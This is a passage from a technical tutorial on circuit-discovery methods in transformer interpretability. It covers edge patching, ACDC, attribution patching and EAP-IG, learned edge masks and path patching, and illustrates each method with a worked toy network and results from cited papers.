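The value we subtract, z_s, must be the sender's output in the current run. Hanna and colleagues note that this can differ from its clean output, because the sender's own input may already contain corrupted values. Suppose we patch f0→f1 and f1→f2 together. Then f1 reads 5 and outputs 25, and the running sum before f2 is 28. Adding 36 − 25 = 11 gives the correct value, 1 + 2 + 36 = 39. Subtracting f1's clean output, 9, would have given 55.

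An attention head has three inputs, so a researcher can also patch an edge into its query alone. This can change which positions the head attends to while leaving the information at those positions unchanged.

### Two edges into the same reader

Patching x→f1 raises the output by 21 and patching f0→f1 raises it by 48, but patching both raises it by 81, not 69. If we increase what f1 receives from *x* by *a* and what it receives from f0 by *b*, the output rises by

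18(a + b) + 3(a + b)²

The square contains the term 6ab, which appears only when both inputs change. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 2, it equals the missing 12.

In a real transformer, every component that reads from the residual stream is non-linear, including the output, because GPT-2 rescales the stream once more before the final matrix. The effect of corrupting several edges together can therefore differ from the sum of their separate effects. The difference can be large when two edges can substitute for each other, as some heads can, since corrupting either one alone then does nothing. A search for a small circuit has to corrupt a thousand edges together, and we can't predict the effect of that from a table of single-edge effects, even a complete one.

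### Normalisation

Adding the difference to the reader's input is exact only if the model does not change a sender's output between adding it to the residual stream and passing it to a reader. GPT-2 meets this condition because each reader normalises only its own copy of the stream.

Suppose normalisation simply divides a vector by its length. The input contributes (3, 0) and a head adds (0, 4), so the stream holds (3, 4). A reader divides this by 5 and works with (0.6, 0.8). To patch in a corrupted head output of (0, 0), we add (0, −4) to the reader's copy before the division. The copy becomes (3, 0) and the reader works with (1, 0), exactly as if the head had sent it (0, 0). Other readers still receive (3, 4).

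The original 2017 transformer and BERT normalise the stream itself after each addition, so it already holds (0.6, 0.8) when the next component reads it. Adding (0, −4) then gives (0.6, −3.2), and removing the head's rescaled share, (0, 0.8), gives (0.6, 0). Neither is correct, since the right answer is still (1, 0). The head writes nothing to the first coordinate, but it affects that coordinate by changing the length that divides the whole vector. The reader's input therefore no longer splits into one independent term per sender. To patch an edge in such a model, we would have to repeat every normalisation between the sender and the reader with the corrupted value included.

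In the comments on *How To Do Patching Fast*, its author agrees that the method doesn't work with normalisation between layers, but knows of no model built that way. Most current language models normalise each component's input instead, so the restriction mainly affects older models.

### Patching many edges with one mask

Li and colleagues introduced an efficient way to patch any set of edges in a single run, and the library AutoCircuit implements it. *How To Do Patching Fast* describes the procedure:

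1. Run the model on the corrupted prompts and store every sender's output. The store is a tensor (a multidimensional table) of shape [n_sources, batch, seq, d_model], for senders, prompts, token positions and vector entries.
2. Start the clean run with a second, empty tensor of the same shape. Each sender writes its live output there as the run proceeds.
3. Before each reader, subtract the second tensor from the first for all earlier senders.
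4. Multiply the differences by the reader's mask, which has one number per sender: 1 to patch that edge and 0 to leave it.
5. Add up the results over the senders, add the total to the reader's input, and let the reader run.

To patch f0→f2 in the toy network, we take the stored values (2, 4, 36) and the live values (1, 2, 9) of *x*, f0 and f1. The differences are (1, 2, 27) and the mask is (0, 1, 0), so f2 receives 12 + 2 = 14, as before. Together, the masks for all readers contain one number per edge.

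Papers differ on what a mask value of 1 means. Li et al. and Hanna et al. use 1 for an edge that keeps its live value, so a reader's input is the sum of *w* · z_u + (1 − *w*) · z′_u over its senders. This is the same intervention with the ones and zeros swapped.

The method is faster but uses more memory. GPT-2 small has 157 senders and vectors of length 768, so 32 prompts of 20 tokens each need about 77 million numbers per tensor, or roughly 310 megabytes at 32-bit precision. The post compared AutoCircuit with Conmy and colleagues' code on a model with two layers and 0.5 million parameters. The older code patches with separate functions called hooks, so its running time depends heavily on the number of edges in the circuit. AutoCircuit always processes the full masks, so its running time doesn't depend heavily on that number. According to the post, AutoCircuit was much faster, but the comparison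 isn't entirely fair because AutoCircuit also saves time by caching earlier layers.

Li and colleagues patched in zeros and means, while most later work uses values from a corrupted prompt. The choice matters more as the number of patched edges grows. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) tests circuits by giving every removed edge its value from the corrupted prompt. When the removed edges were given means instead, two of its circuits for completing the documentation of Python functions scored 0.00, while one in another model still scored 0.92.

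### ACDC: testing the edges one by one

In 2023, Conmy and colleagues published ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), the first widely used search over edges. It starts with the whole graph and works backward from the output. At each reader, it tests the incoming edges one at a time. It gives the edge its corrupted value, runs the model and measures how far the predictions have moved from those of the intact model, usually by KL divergence. If the divergence grows by less than a threshold τ, the edge stays corrupted for the rest of the search. Otherwise the algorithm restores it.

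We can run this on the toy network, using the distance of *Y* from 36 in place of the KL divergence. With τ = 10, the algorithm removes four edges. Removing the edges from *x* and f0 to *Y* adds 1 and 2 to the distance, and removing the edges from *x* and f0 to f2 adds 2 and 4. Six edges remain, and the output is 45, so the total error is 9. The threshold limits how much each removal can increase the error, but not the total, so many small increases can add up to a large error.

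ACDC tests each edge with all earlier removals in place, so it accounts for some of the interactions that single-edge effects miss, but its result therefore depends on the order of the tests. With τ = 35, the algorithm removes every edge into Y and f2 except f2→Y and f1→f2, which brings the output to 72. If it tests f0→f1 next, removing that edge raises the output by 32, and removing x→f1 afterward raises it by another 22, so the algorithm removes both. The remaining circuit has no connection to the input, and the output is 126, the fully corrupted value. If the algorithm tests x→f1 first, removing it raises the output by 14, but removing f0→f1 would then raise it by 40, so that edge stays. The search ends with the chain x→f0→f1→f2→Y and an output of 86. Conmy and colleagues test later layers before earlier ones, and report one case in which the order changed their results.

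ACDC's best-known result is on prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a later year. It kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of which earlier manual work had already found. ACDC was less reliable on other tasks. On the indirect object task, it missed the heads that make the correct name less likely when it used the logit difference, and found them only with KL divergence and very small thresholds. On two small models compiled with Tracr, it did poorly when it patched in corrupted values but recovered the circuits perfectly when it patched in zeros.

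ACDC needs at least one forward pass per edge, or more than 32,000 for GPT-2 small.

### Edge attribution patching: estimating every effect at once

In the same year, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced these tests with a gradient estimate. Neel Nanda had already proposed attribution patching, which estimates the effect of a patch from the slope of the metric at the clean run. Syed and colleagues applied it to every edge and called the result edge attribution patching, or EAP. The score of an edge from *u* to *v* is

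score(u→v) = (z′_u − z_u) · ∂M/∂(input of v)

where M is the metric and the dot multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. The first factor depends only on the sender and the second only on the reader. One forward pass on the corrupted prompt and one on the clean prompt give all the sender differences, and one backward pass gives all the reader gradients. In GPT-2 small, 157 differences and 445 gradients at each token position are enough to score all 32,491 edges.

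ACDC tests each edge once, so the number of forward passes grows with the number of edges, which is at most quadratic in the number of nodes, not exponential as Syed and colleagues write. Their method still needs far fewer passes, three instead of 32,000.

In the toy network, the gradient at f1's input is 18 and f0's output changes by 2, so the estimate for f0→f1 is 36. The exact effect is 48. To see where the difference comes from, we can apply the patch gradually, with a mask value *m* that goes from 0 to 1:

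Y(m) = 36 + 36m + 12m²

At *m* = 1 this gives 84, the output of the full patch. EAP uses the slope at *m* = 0 and omits the last term. In AutoCircuit, this slope is the gradient of the output with respect to the edge's mask value.

EAP's estimates can be poor on a real model. Syed and colleagues compared them with exact edge effects in a small model that completes Python documentation and found an R² of only 0.27. The slope of the best-fitting line suggested that EAP overstates effects about twofold. For the edges with the largest errors, the effect levels off as the patch grows stronger, so extrapolating from the initial slope gives too high an estimate. In the toy network, the effect grows faster as the patch grows stronger, so the estimate is too low.

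EAP nevertheless recovered the known circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks. Finding a circuit requires ranking the important edges near the top, which is possible even when the estimated effect sizes are wrong. Syed and colleagues recommend running EAP first and then ACDC on the remaining edges, which worked better than EAP alone on the documentation task.

EAP also fails wherever the metric is flat at the clean input. KL divergence is always flat there because it is at its minimum of zero, so every edge scores zero. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes the same problem for other metrics, where an edge can have a causal effect even though the slope at the clean input is close to zero.

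### Averaging the gradient along the way

Hanna and colleagues addressed this in 2024 with EAP-IG, where IG stands for integrated gradients, an older method for finding which input tokens matter. EAP-IG keeps the sender difference but averages the reader's gradient over *m* runs, each on a blend of the two prompts' token vectors. Run *k* uses vectors that are *k*/*m* of the way from the corrupted ones to the clean ones. Hanna and colleagues found that *m* = 5 was enough, so the backward passes take about five times as much compute as in EAP. Because most of the blends differ from the clean prompt, the method also works with KL divergence.

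In the toy network, five steps set the input to 1.8, 1.6, 1.4, 1.2 and 1.0. The gradient at f1's input is 18*x*, with a mean of 25.2, so the estimate for f0→f1 is 50.4. With more steps it approaches 54. With a single step it is 36, because the only run is then the clean one and the method reduces to EAP. EAP and EAP-IG differ from the exact effect on three edges:

| Edge | Exact | EAP | EAP-IG, many steps |
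|---|---|---|---|
| x→f0 | +54 | +42 | +60 |
| x→f1 | +21 | +18 | +27 |
| f0→f1 | +48 | +36 | +54 |

EAP-IG overshoots because it blends the whole input, while an edge patch changes only one edge. As the blend moves from clean to corrupted, f1's input rises from 3 to 6, but patching f0→f1 only raises it from 3 to 5. The exact effects of the four edges out of *x* add up to 78, 12 less than the total effect of 90, because x→f0 and x→f1 interact at f1. EAP-IG overshoots by splitting this 12 equally between the two edges, so its four scores add up to 90. It is closer to the exact effect than EAP on two of the three edges and further off on x→f1.

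Hanna and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-2 small. EAP-IG's scores correlated better with exact effects than EAP's did, at above 0.8 on all six tasks, but their errors were not consistently smaller. EAP-IG's ranking overlapped more with the exact one only among roughly the top 50 edges, though this was enough to improve the circuits. To measure a circuit's faithfulness, they gave every edge outside it corrupted values and calculated the share of the gap between the clean and corrupted scores that the circuit recovered. On subject–verb agreement, EAP circuits were completely unfaithful below 1,000 edges. One reason was that little else works without the edge from the token vectors to the first MLP, which EAP scored too low and EAP-IG scored highly.

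Choosing edges by their exact effects did not always produce the most faithful circuit. On the indirect object task, circuits chosen this way quickly passed 0.8 faithfulness, while both gradient methods levelled off at 0.6. But when the model had to name a category, as in "diamonds, and other", EAP-IG with KL divergence found a fully faithful circuit of 2,000 edges, and exact effects did not. An exact effect is measured by corrupting one edge while all the others stay clean, whereas a circuit test corrupts tens of thousands of edges together, and their interactions can be large. Hanna and colleagues also suggest that the better-scoring circuit may leave out heads that hurt the model's performance.

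### Learning the mask

A third approach trains the mask values. Li and colleagues used it in 2023 to make GPT-2 small produce less toxic text. They gave each of its 11,611 edges a weight between 0 and 1, where 1 keeps the edge and 0 replaces its value. All weights started at 1. They trained the weights to lower the model's loss on ordinary text and raise its loss on toxic text, with a growing penalty for removing edges, then rounded each weight to 0 or 1.

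Setting 12 edges to zero lowered the average toxicity score of the model's continuations from about 0.45 to 0.33. On the most toxic prompts, the score fell from 0.94 to 0.57, and the loss on ordinary text hardly changed. Ordinary fine-tuning nearly eliminated toxic output, but it raised the loss on normal text that followed a toxic passage from 4.6 to 7.4, while removing the edges left that loss at 4.6. The search looked for edges whose removal stops the behavior, not for a set that produces it on its own, so the 12 edges show where the mechanism can be interrupted but don't describe how it works.

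Edge Pruning, the method of Bhaskar and colleagues, trains masks to remove as many edges as possible while keeping the predictions close to those of the full model. In CodeLlama-13B, the circuits it found kept fewer than 0.04 percent of the edges, or roughly 1,500, and still matched the full model's performance.

Training adjusts all the masks together, so it accounts for interactions between edges. But a partial weight sends the reader a mixture that neither prompt produces, and rounding the weight can change the result. In the toy network, patching f0→f1 halfway gives 57, while rounding the weight gives either 36 or 84.

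### Edge methods in 2025 and 2026

EAP-IG has since become a common choice. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses both EAP-IG and relevance patching for a large comparison of circuits. Relevance patching replaces the gradient with a different backward signal and needs only one backward pass. Elimadi also relies on EAP-IG, and tried a newer variant, EAP-GP, only in a pilot.

Researchers don't always check the edges that these scores select. *Thinking Sparks!* (Park, Jeong and Kang, 2025) used EAP-IG to find attention heads that become active when a language model learns to reason at length. The paper verified that its circuits were faithful, but tested the heads' importance by setting whole heads to zero, which is a node intervention. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, zeroing the heads lowered the score on the 2024 AIME mathematics contest from 30.0 to 26.6 percent, a difference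 of one problem out of 30. In the 7-billion-parameter model, removing the corresponding heads raised the score from 40.0 to 53.3 percent. These results are weak evidence that the selected heads matter for reasoning, and they don't test the individual edges.

Exact testing is still worth the extra computation for some purposes. In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) adapted ACDC to vision transformers. They made corrupted images by cutting out the object and filling the gap with plausible background, and treated all heads in a layer as a single receiver to reduce the number of edges. Their circuits were about a tenth the size of EAP-IG circuits with similar accuracy. In one model, keeping fewer than 10 percent of the edges gave nearly perfect accuracy, while EAP was hardly better than removing edges at random. However, circuits for the same class of object from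 different samples shared only about 60 to 80 percent of their combined edges. Żukowska and colleagues think the model contains several overlapping circuits that can do the same job. The order in which ACDC tests edges may also contribute to the differences.

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) traces most of the error in these first-order estimates to the non-linear response of the rest of the network. It corrects for this by adding the next term of the expansion, ½ δᵀHδ, where δ is the change in the activation and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the metric. Computing this term takes one extra backward pass. On f0→f1, the change is 2 and the second derivative is 6, so the correction is 12 and the estimate becomes exactly 48. Real models are not quadratic, so one correction can overshoot. Splitting the patch into five smaller steps reduced the error by up to 82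 percent in Llama-3.1-8B. The size of the correction relative to the first estimate also helps show when that estimate is unreliable. For f0→f1 this ratio is 12/36, or one third, and a value near 1 means that the first estimate could even have the wrong sign.

Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, observe that many of attribution patching's errors on a prompt have the same sign. They measure a small sample of effects exactly, shift all the other estimates by the median error in the sample, and use the remaining computing time to measure the effects with the largest estimates. In Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17 to 26 percent compared with using the same computing time only to measure the effects with the largest estimates. In the toy network, EAP's errors also have the same sign, since its estimates are too low on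 three edges and exact on the other seven.

Both papers tested their corrections on heads, neurons and similar components, not on edges. They also estimate the effect of patching only one component at a time. Zhang and Wang point out that patching several together adds an interaction term for each pair, which their correction leaves out. The edges of GPT-2 small form about 528 million such pairs.

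## Path patching: changing the input to a chosen route through the model

Patching the edge f0→f1 in the toy network raised the output by 48. The patch affected two routes, because f1 feeds both the output and f2. Path patching can change just one of these routes. It uses the treeified view, where every path from the input to the output starts at its own copy of the input.

To patch x→f0→f1→Y, we set x₄ to 2 and leave the other seven copies at 1. The copy of f0 on this path outputs 4, so the copy of f1 that reads it receives 1 + 4 = 5 and adds 25. The copy of f1 that feeds f2 still outputs 9, so f2 still adds 24. The output is 1 + 2 + 25 + 24 = 52, which is 16 more than in the clean run. The route through f2 accounts for the other 32.

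Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues introduced path patching as a general method in 2023. They took the name from Wang and colleagues, whose 2022 procedure measures how one attention head affects another.

### Stating and scoring a hypothesis

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues test a hypothesis that lists the important paths through the model. They give the clean input to these paths and the corrupted input to all others. The output should stay the same, and if it changes, the list leaves out something that matters. Node and edge patching, by contrast, usually corrupt the part under study and look for a change in the output.

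Let Y(clean) be the ordinary output, Y_H the output under hypothesis H, and δ a measure of the distance between two outputs, such as the absolute difference or the KL divergence. The average unexplained effect is

AUE(H) = average of δ( Y(clean), Y_H(clean, corrupted) )

over many pairs of inputs. To put this number on a common scale, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues divide it by the average total effect (ATE), which is the AUE when the list is empty and every path receives the corrupted input:

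proportion explained = 1 − AUE(H) / ATE

With our single pair of inputs, the ATE is 126 − 36 = 90.

| Important paths | Output | Unexplained effect | Proportion explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 126 | 90 | 0% |
| x→f0→f1→f2→Y | 86 | 50 | 44% |
| the same, plus x→f0→f1→Y | 66 | 30 | 67% |
| all four paths through f1 | 45 | 9 | 90% |
| all eight | 36 | 0 | 100% |

The proportion explained can be negative. Suppose the corrupted input is −1, and the hypothesis lists every path except the two that use the edge f0→f1. Corrupting these two paths lowers the output from 36 to 12, while corrupting everything lowers it only to 18. The proportion explained is therefore 1 − 24/18, or −33 percent. This happens because f1 squares its input, so its output stays the same if both parts of that input change sign but falls if only one does.

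The AUE measures the distance for each pair of inputs before averaging, so errors of +16 on one prompt and −16 on another average to 16. If we averaged the outputs first, the two errors would cancel and the hypothesis would look perfect. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues note that Wang and colleagues' faithfulness score has this weakness. But cancellation is sometimes useful. When a prompt asks which of two animals is bigger, the model's answer may partly reflect how common each animal's name is. If the data also include each prompt with "smaller" in place of "bigger", averaging first removes the effect of name frequency and leaves the part of the answer that depends on the animals' sizes.

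The denominator can mislead too. Suppose we measure the model's loss, the penalty for giving the correct next token a low probability. If the model is usually right and confident, corrupting everything makes the loss very high, so even a poor hypothesis seems to explain nearly 100 percent. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suggest comparing with the loss of a uniform guess instead.

### One corrupted input for all unimportant paths

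If we sampled a different corrupted input for each unimportant path, the result would depend on how we draw the network. Earlier we replaced f2 with two parallel heads that each return *z*, which left the network's output unchanged. If f2 is unimportant, the two heads together should be too. On the corrupted input 2, each head outputs 42, and their sum is 84, the same as f2's output. If one head received 2 and the other received 3, they would output 42 and 90. Their sum would be 132, but f2 outputs 84 on input 2 and 180 on input 3. In a real model, such a mixture can give later components values they have never received before.

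Using the same corrupted input also lets a researcher leave out paths that cancel. Suppose a head erases information, so that f0(x) is approximately −x. The direct path from x and the path through the head then sum to about zero on every input. Corrupting either path alone changes the output, but corrupting both with the same input does not. With two different corrupted inputs, the paths would no longer cancel, so the researcher would have to include both.

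### Single-path effects don't add up

The table shows what happens when we corrupt each of the eight paths alone.

| Path | Output | Change from 36 |
|---|---|---|
| x→Y | 37 | +1 |
| x→f0→Y | 38 | +2 |
| x→f1→Y | 43 | +7 |
| x→f0→f1→Y | 52 | +16 |
| x→f2→Y | 38 | +2 |
| x→f0→f2→Y | 40 | +4 |
| x→f1→f2→Y | 50 | +14 |
| x→f0→f1→f2→Y | 68 | +32 |

The changes add up to 78, but corrupting all eight paths raises the output by 90. The difference of 12 comes from the same interaction at f1 as in edge patching, now split between f1's two copies. At the copy that feeds the output, corrupting both inputs adds 27, which is 4 more than 7 + 16. The same extra 4 appears at the copy that feeds f2, and f2 doubles it to 8.

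Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove a general version of this for components. The effect of patching a set of components is the sum of their separate effects plus an interaction term for every subset of two or more. The same algebra applies to paths. Eight paths have 247 such subsets, but only two have a non-zero interaction in the toy network.

In GPT-2 small, the interactions can be large. Vaidyanathan and colleagues corrupted attention heads on 1,000 pairs of prompts from the indirect object task. Corrupting the 26 heads of the known circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, and corrupting all the other heads lowered it by 1.44. Corrupting all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68, less than corrupting the circuit alone. The heads outside the circuit push the model toward the right name when the circuit is intact, but toward the wrong name when it is corrupted. As with edges, the effects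 of single paths therefore predict poorly which list of paths will score well.

### Path-specific effects and causal scrubbing

Path patching computes what causal mediation analysis calls a path-specific effect, which Judea Pearl defined in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013, first published in 2001). The analyst gives the cause its new value along selected routes to the outcome and keeps its reference value along all others. The effect is the resulting change in the outcome. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues point out that their method is the same calculation for a model without randomness. Pearl's selected routes correspond to their unimportant paths, because both receive the changed input.

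In studies of people, it is often impossible to measure this effect. In x→f0→f1→Y, f1 must receive the value 4 from f0, while the other nodes that use f0 must still receive 2. If f0 were a patient's blood pressure, it would need to have two values at once. Statisticians call such a variable a recanting witness because it lies on both the route under study and a route around the mediator. Vaidyanathan and colleagues observe that this happens for every component in a transformer, because the residual stream always offers a route around the component. But in a transformer, a researcher can compute f0 twice, once on each input, and send one result to f1 and the other to the remaining nodes.

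Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues published in 2022, tests more detailed hypotheses. The researcher also states what each node computes, and may replace the node's input with any other input that gives the same answer. For example, if a head only detects whether there is a number before a hyphen, the researcher can use any prompt with another number there. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues describe path patching as a special case that makes no such claims about nodes. It takes less computation because each test needs only one clean and one corrupted input, while causal scrubbing generally needs more. However, a successful path hypothesis shows only where the relevant information travels, not what the information is or what the components do with it.

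### The induction experiment

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used path patching to study induction heads, attention heads that continue a pattern from earlier in the text. GPT-2 splits "Nathan" into the tokens "N" and "athan". If "Nathan" has already occurred, the model is much more confident that "athan" will follow a later "N".

The standard explanation involves two heads. Let *j* be the position of the earlier "athan" and *i* the position of the later "N". In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from *j* to the position before it and adds information to the stream at *j* that the previous token was "N". In the second layer, an induction head matches the "N" at *i* with this information, so it attends to *j* and copies the token there to the output. If this is the whole mechanism, the induction head's query needs only the token at *i*, its key needs only the output of the previous-token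 head at *j*, and its value needs only the token at *j*.

They tested this on a model with two layers of eight heads and no MLPs, trained on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. The model supplies token positions to queries and keys but not to values, so positions never enter the residual stream. From the attention patterns, they identified head 0.0 as a previous-token head and heads 1.5 and 1.6 as induction heads. They used the first 300 tokens of 100,000 held-out texts and drew the corrupted inputs from the same set. The metric was the absolute change in the model's loss on each actual next token.

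All paths that bypass the two induction heads stayed clean throughout. Corrupting every path through these heads changed the loss by 0.702 per token on average, and a change of this size scores 0 percent. A hypothesis scores 100 percent only if the loss stays the same on every token.

| Hypothesis | What the induction heads can use | Proportion explained |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | The standard explanation | 28.2% |
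| Positional | Adds the same tokens as transformed by first-layer heads | 48.6% |
| Long | Adds two more recent tokens for the query and the key | 55.2% |
| Final | Adds the token at *j* for the key of head 1.5 | 73.5% |

The standard explanation therefore accounted for little more than a quarter of the effect. When the researchers restricted only one input of the induction heads and left the other two clean, it accounted for 64.1 percent of the effect for the value, about 53 percent for the key and 48.7 percent for the query, so each of its three parts left out something important.

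The first refinement came from the attention patterns. In some first-layer heads, tokens attend strongly to themselves, so much of the head's output at each position is a transformed copy of the token there. The induction heads could have learned to read this copy along with the original. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues therefore added the paths from the token at *i* through all eight first-layer heads to the query, and the corresponding paths from *j* to the value. The query's figure rose to 72.6 percent and the value's to 86.2. For the key, they added the paths from the token just before *j* through all eight heads, but removed the tokens before that one, which the initial hypothesis had allowed. The key's figure rose only slightly, to 55.8 percent.

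The small gain suggested that the earlier tokens mattered. Head 0.6 attends to several recent tokens, so the model may look for a place where two or three tokens in a row match. The researchers let the query and key use a window of three tokens, the shortest that worked well, and the total rose to 55.2 percent.

To find what was still missing, they looked at individual texts and marked the tokens where head 1.5's missing paths changed the loss. The patched model often did worse on names that had already appeared, such as "Newport". The researchers propose that head 1.5 also makes tokens more likely to be predicted again once they have appeared, especially tokens that tend to recur, which they call parroting. This requires the head's attention to position *j* to depend on the token there, so its key needs that token as well as the one before it. Adding the paths that carry the token at *j*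 to the key brought the total to 73.5 percent.

Results on subsets of the data support this explanation. Before the last refinement, the hypothesis explained about 76 percent of the effect on tokens where induction helps, but only about 46 percent on less common tokens that had already appeared. The last 18.3 points came from parroting, not induction, so the final figure measures how much of these two heads' behavior the paths explain rather than how well we understand induction.

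### Limits of the score

A high proportion explained shows that the listed paths are sufficient, not that the list is complete. Suppose a model's output is the majority vote of five identical components. Any three determine the output, so a list of three gets a perfect score even though the other two have the same role. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues expect something similar when several related cues feed a component whose response levels off. The strongest cues may already bring the component to its limit, which makes the weaker cues seem unnecessary.

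The score also applies only to the tested distribution of inputs. A path that matters on other inputs may look unimportant on these because it carries nothing relevant or because its effect cancels with another path's. Even within the tested distribution, an average can hide rare inputs on which the hypothesis fails badly, and a small sample may not contain them. If rare failures matter, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suggest using the largest unexplained effect instead of the average. They regard a good score as one piece of evidence, because proving a hypothesis would require testing every possible input.

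### Testing is cheap, but searching is expensive

GPT-2 small has about 10¹⁷ paths, but testing one hypothesis about them can take little compute. All unimportant paths share one corrupted input, so most copies of a component compute the same value, which software can compute once and reuse. For example, suppose only the path x→f0→f1→f2→Y is important. The tree contains seven copies of the three components, but f0 has only two distinct inputs, f1 has two and f2 has one, so five evaluations are enough. In general, if a hypothesis treats *n* paths differently from all the others, each component needs at most *n* + 1 evaluations.

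The exponential computation comes from searching for a good hypothesis. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tried a simple search on prompts such as "The organization estimates that 40-". They first marked all paths through attention heads as unimportant, then restored heads in order of their individual effects. In GPT-2 small, restoring 8 of the 144 heads explained 98.0 percent of the effect. But because this search selects whole heads, restoring a head restores every path through it, including unimportant ones.

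Another strategy is to work backward from the output. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) did this for prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15". The researchers corrupted a prompt by changing the last two digits of the first year to 01. They looked first for components that affect the logits directly, then for components that act through those, and so on toward the input.

### Isolating Path Effects

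Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *IPE*, automated the backward search. The name stands for Isolating Path Effects. To measure one path, their method passes a change along it from component to component. If a component *c* normally reads z_c and receives a change Δ from the previous component on the path, it sends on

f_c(z_c + Δ) − f_c(z_c)

For the longest path in the toy network, the change in *x* is 1. The head f0 passes on a change of 4 − 2 = 2, f1 passes on (3 + 2)² − 3² = 16, and f2 passes on 2 × 28 − 2 × 12 = 32. The output rises by 32, as it did in the treeified network. Only the components on the path need to run, so the computation needed to measure one path is proportional to its length. *Observable Propagation* (2023) also patches single paths without building the tree.

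The search begins with the components that feed the output directly. It replaces each component's contribution to the output with its corrupted value and keeps the partial path if the effect reaches a threshold. It then extends each surviving path backward one component at a time, testing each extension, until the path reaches the input or its effect falls below the threshold.

With a threshold of 10 in the toy network, the search first keeps f1→Y (effect 27) and f2→Y (effect 60). It then extends these to f0→f1→Y and f1→f2→Y, and ends with three complete paths, x→f0→f1→Y, x→f1→f2→Y and x→f0→f1→f2→Y. The search tests 13 of the 15 partial and complete paths, so it saves little in a network this small. In a deep model, dropping one partial path near the output can rule out a very large number of complete paths.

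Brunello and colleagues also considered searching forward from the input. But measuring the full effect of a path that stops partway through the model requires running the rest of the model. They tried estimating the effect with gradients instead, but the estimates were poor in the early layers, where they would have to make the first decisions in a forward search.

They compared their results with the known indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small, leaving out the heads that lower the score of the correct name. The search recovered 97.5 percent of the circuit's nodes but only 47.6 percent of its edges. These figures don't count the nodes and edges that the search found outside the known circuit. Part of the gap may arise because Wang and colleagues let a signal between two heads pass through MLPs, so one of their connections can correspond to several edges in this search. Lowering the threshold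 finds more of the circuit, but the number of paths to test grows exponentially. The method did well on a benchmark with GPT-2 small but poorly with the larger Qwen2.5, perhaps because the search covered too little of that model.

The search relies on the assumption that extending a partial path never increases its effect. Brunello and colleagues state this assumption but do not prove it. It holds in the toy network when the corrupted input is 2. The partial path f1→Y has an effect of 27, and its extensions to *x* and f0 have effects of 7 and 16.

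The search fails when the corrupted input is −1. f1's input is then −3 instead of 3, but its output is still 9, so patching f1→Y has no effect and the search drops it at any threshold above zero. The search therefore misses x→f1→Y and x→f0→f1→Y. Patching either path alone lowers the output by 8, because corrupting only one of f1's two inputs reduces its output from 9 to 1. The same can happen in a real model wherever changes in a component's inputs offset each other.

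Brunello and colleagues observe that longer paths tend to have smaller effects in transformers, so their search usually stops early. In the toy network, however, the longest path has the largest effect.

### Scores that add up to the total effect

In *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026) score paths so that the scores always add up to the total effect. They change the input gradually from one value to the other, multiply the derivatives along each path at each step, and integrate the result. For x→f0→f1→Y, the derivatives are 2, 6*x* and 1, so the contribution is the integral of 12*x* from 1 to 2, which is 18.

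| Path | Effect of corrupting it alone | Path contribution |
|---|---|---|
| x→f1→Y | 7 | 9 |
| x→f0→f1→Y | 16 | 18 |
| x→f1→f2→Y | 14 | 18 |
| x→f0→f1→f2→Y | 32 | 36 |
| The other four together | 9 | 9 |
| Total | 78 | 90 |

The contributions include the missing 12 because the method, like EAP-IG, splits each interaction equally. But a path's contribution doesn't predict how the output changes when we corrupt that path alone. When the corrupted input is −1, x→f1→Y and x→f0→f1→Y each contribute 0, although corrupting either one lowers the output by 8. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) also distinguishes contributions from the effects of interventions. Contributions along different paths add up in a locally linear model, but removing a component also changes what the remaining components compute, so the effects of interventions may not add up.

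Liu and colleagues also developed a search for the strongest paths that doesn't rely on Brunello and colleagues' assumption. For each partial path, their algorithm calculates an upper limit on the contribution of every complete path that contains it. It always extends the partial path with the highest limit. Once a complete path's contribution exceeds every remaining limit, no unexplored path can be stronger. On a laptop, the algorithm handled a network with 12 layers of 128 neurons, which has about 10²⁸ paths. In their tests, the running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of paths requested, but this isn't guaranteed.

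They applied the method to image classifiers and a model of the mouse retina. In a network that recognises handwritten digits, they studied a neuron that was active on images of a 3 but contributed almost nothing to the score for 3. It had 16,384 onward paths, and their positive and negative contributions nearly cancelled. A score for the whole neuron would also be near zero if all its paths were weak. They also tested pairs of attention heads in a vision transformer, but they didn't test a language model.

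*Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) ranks paths by how much signal flows along them, then tests the ranking by adding noise to the nodes on a small fraction of the highest-flow paths. This made the model's predictions substantially worse. However, the noise also reached every other path through those nodes, so the experiment supports the choice of nodes but doesn't show that these particular paths through them matter.

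### Skill paths

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Path*, deal with interactions by giving them a separate term. In a transformer layer, the MLP reads the sum of the stream *X* and the attention output. They rewrite its output as

mlp(attn(X) + X) = mlp(attn(X)) + mlp(X) + compensation

where the compensation term is whatever makes the two sides equal. In the toy network, f1 computes (x + f0)², which is x² + f0² plus a compensation term of 2 · x · f0. On the clean input, these three terms are 1, 4 and 4. On the corrupted input, they are 4, 16 and 16. The output of f1 rises by 27, and 12 of this comes from the compensation term.

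The decomposition is exact, but skill paths leave out the compensation terms, so no path includes the interaction, even when it accounts for a large part of the change. The decomposition also separates interactions only within a layer. The stream entering a layer is already a sum of earlier outputs, and the layer's components respond to it non-linearly, so paths from different earlier layers can still interact there.

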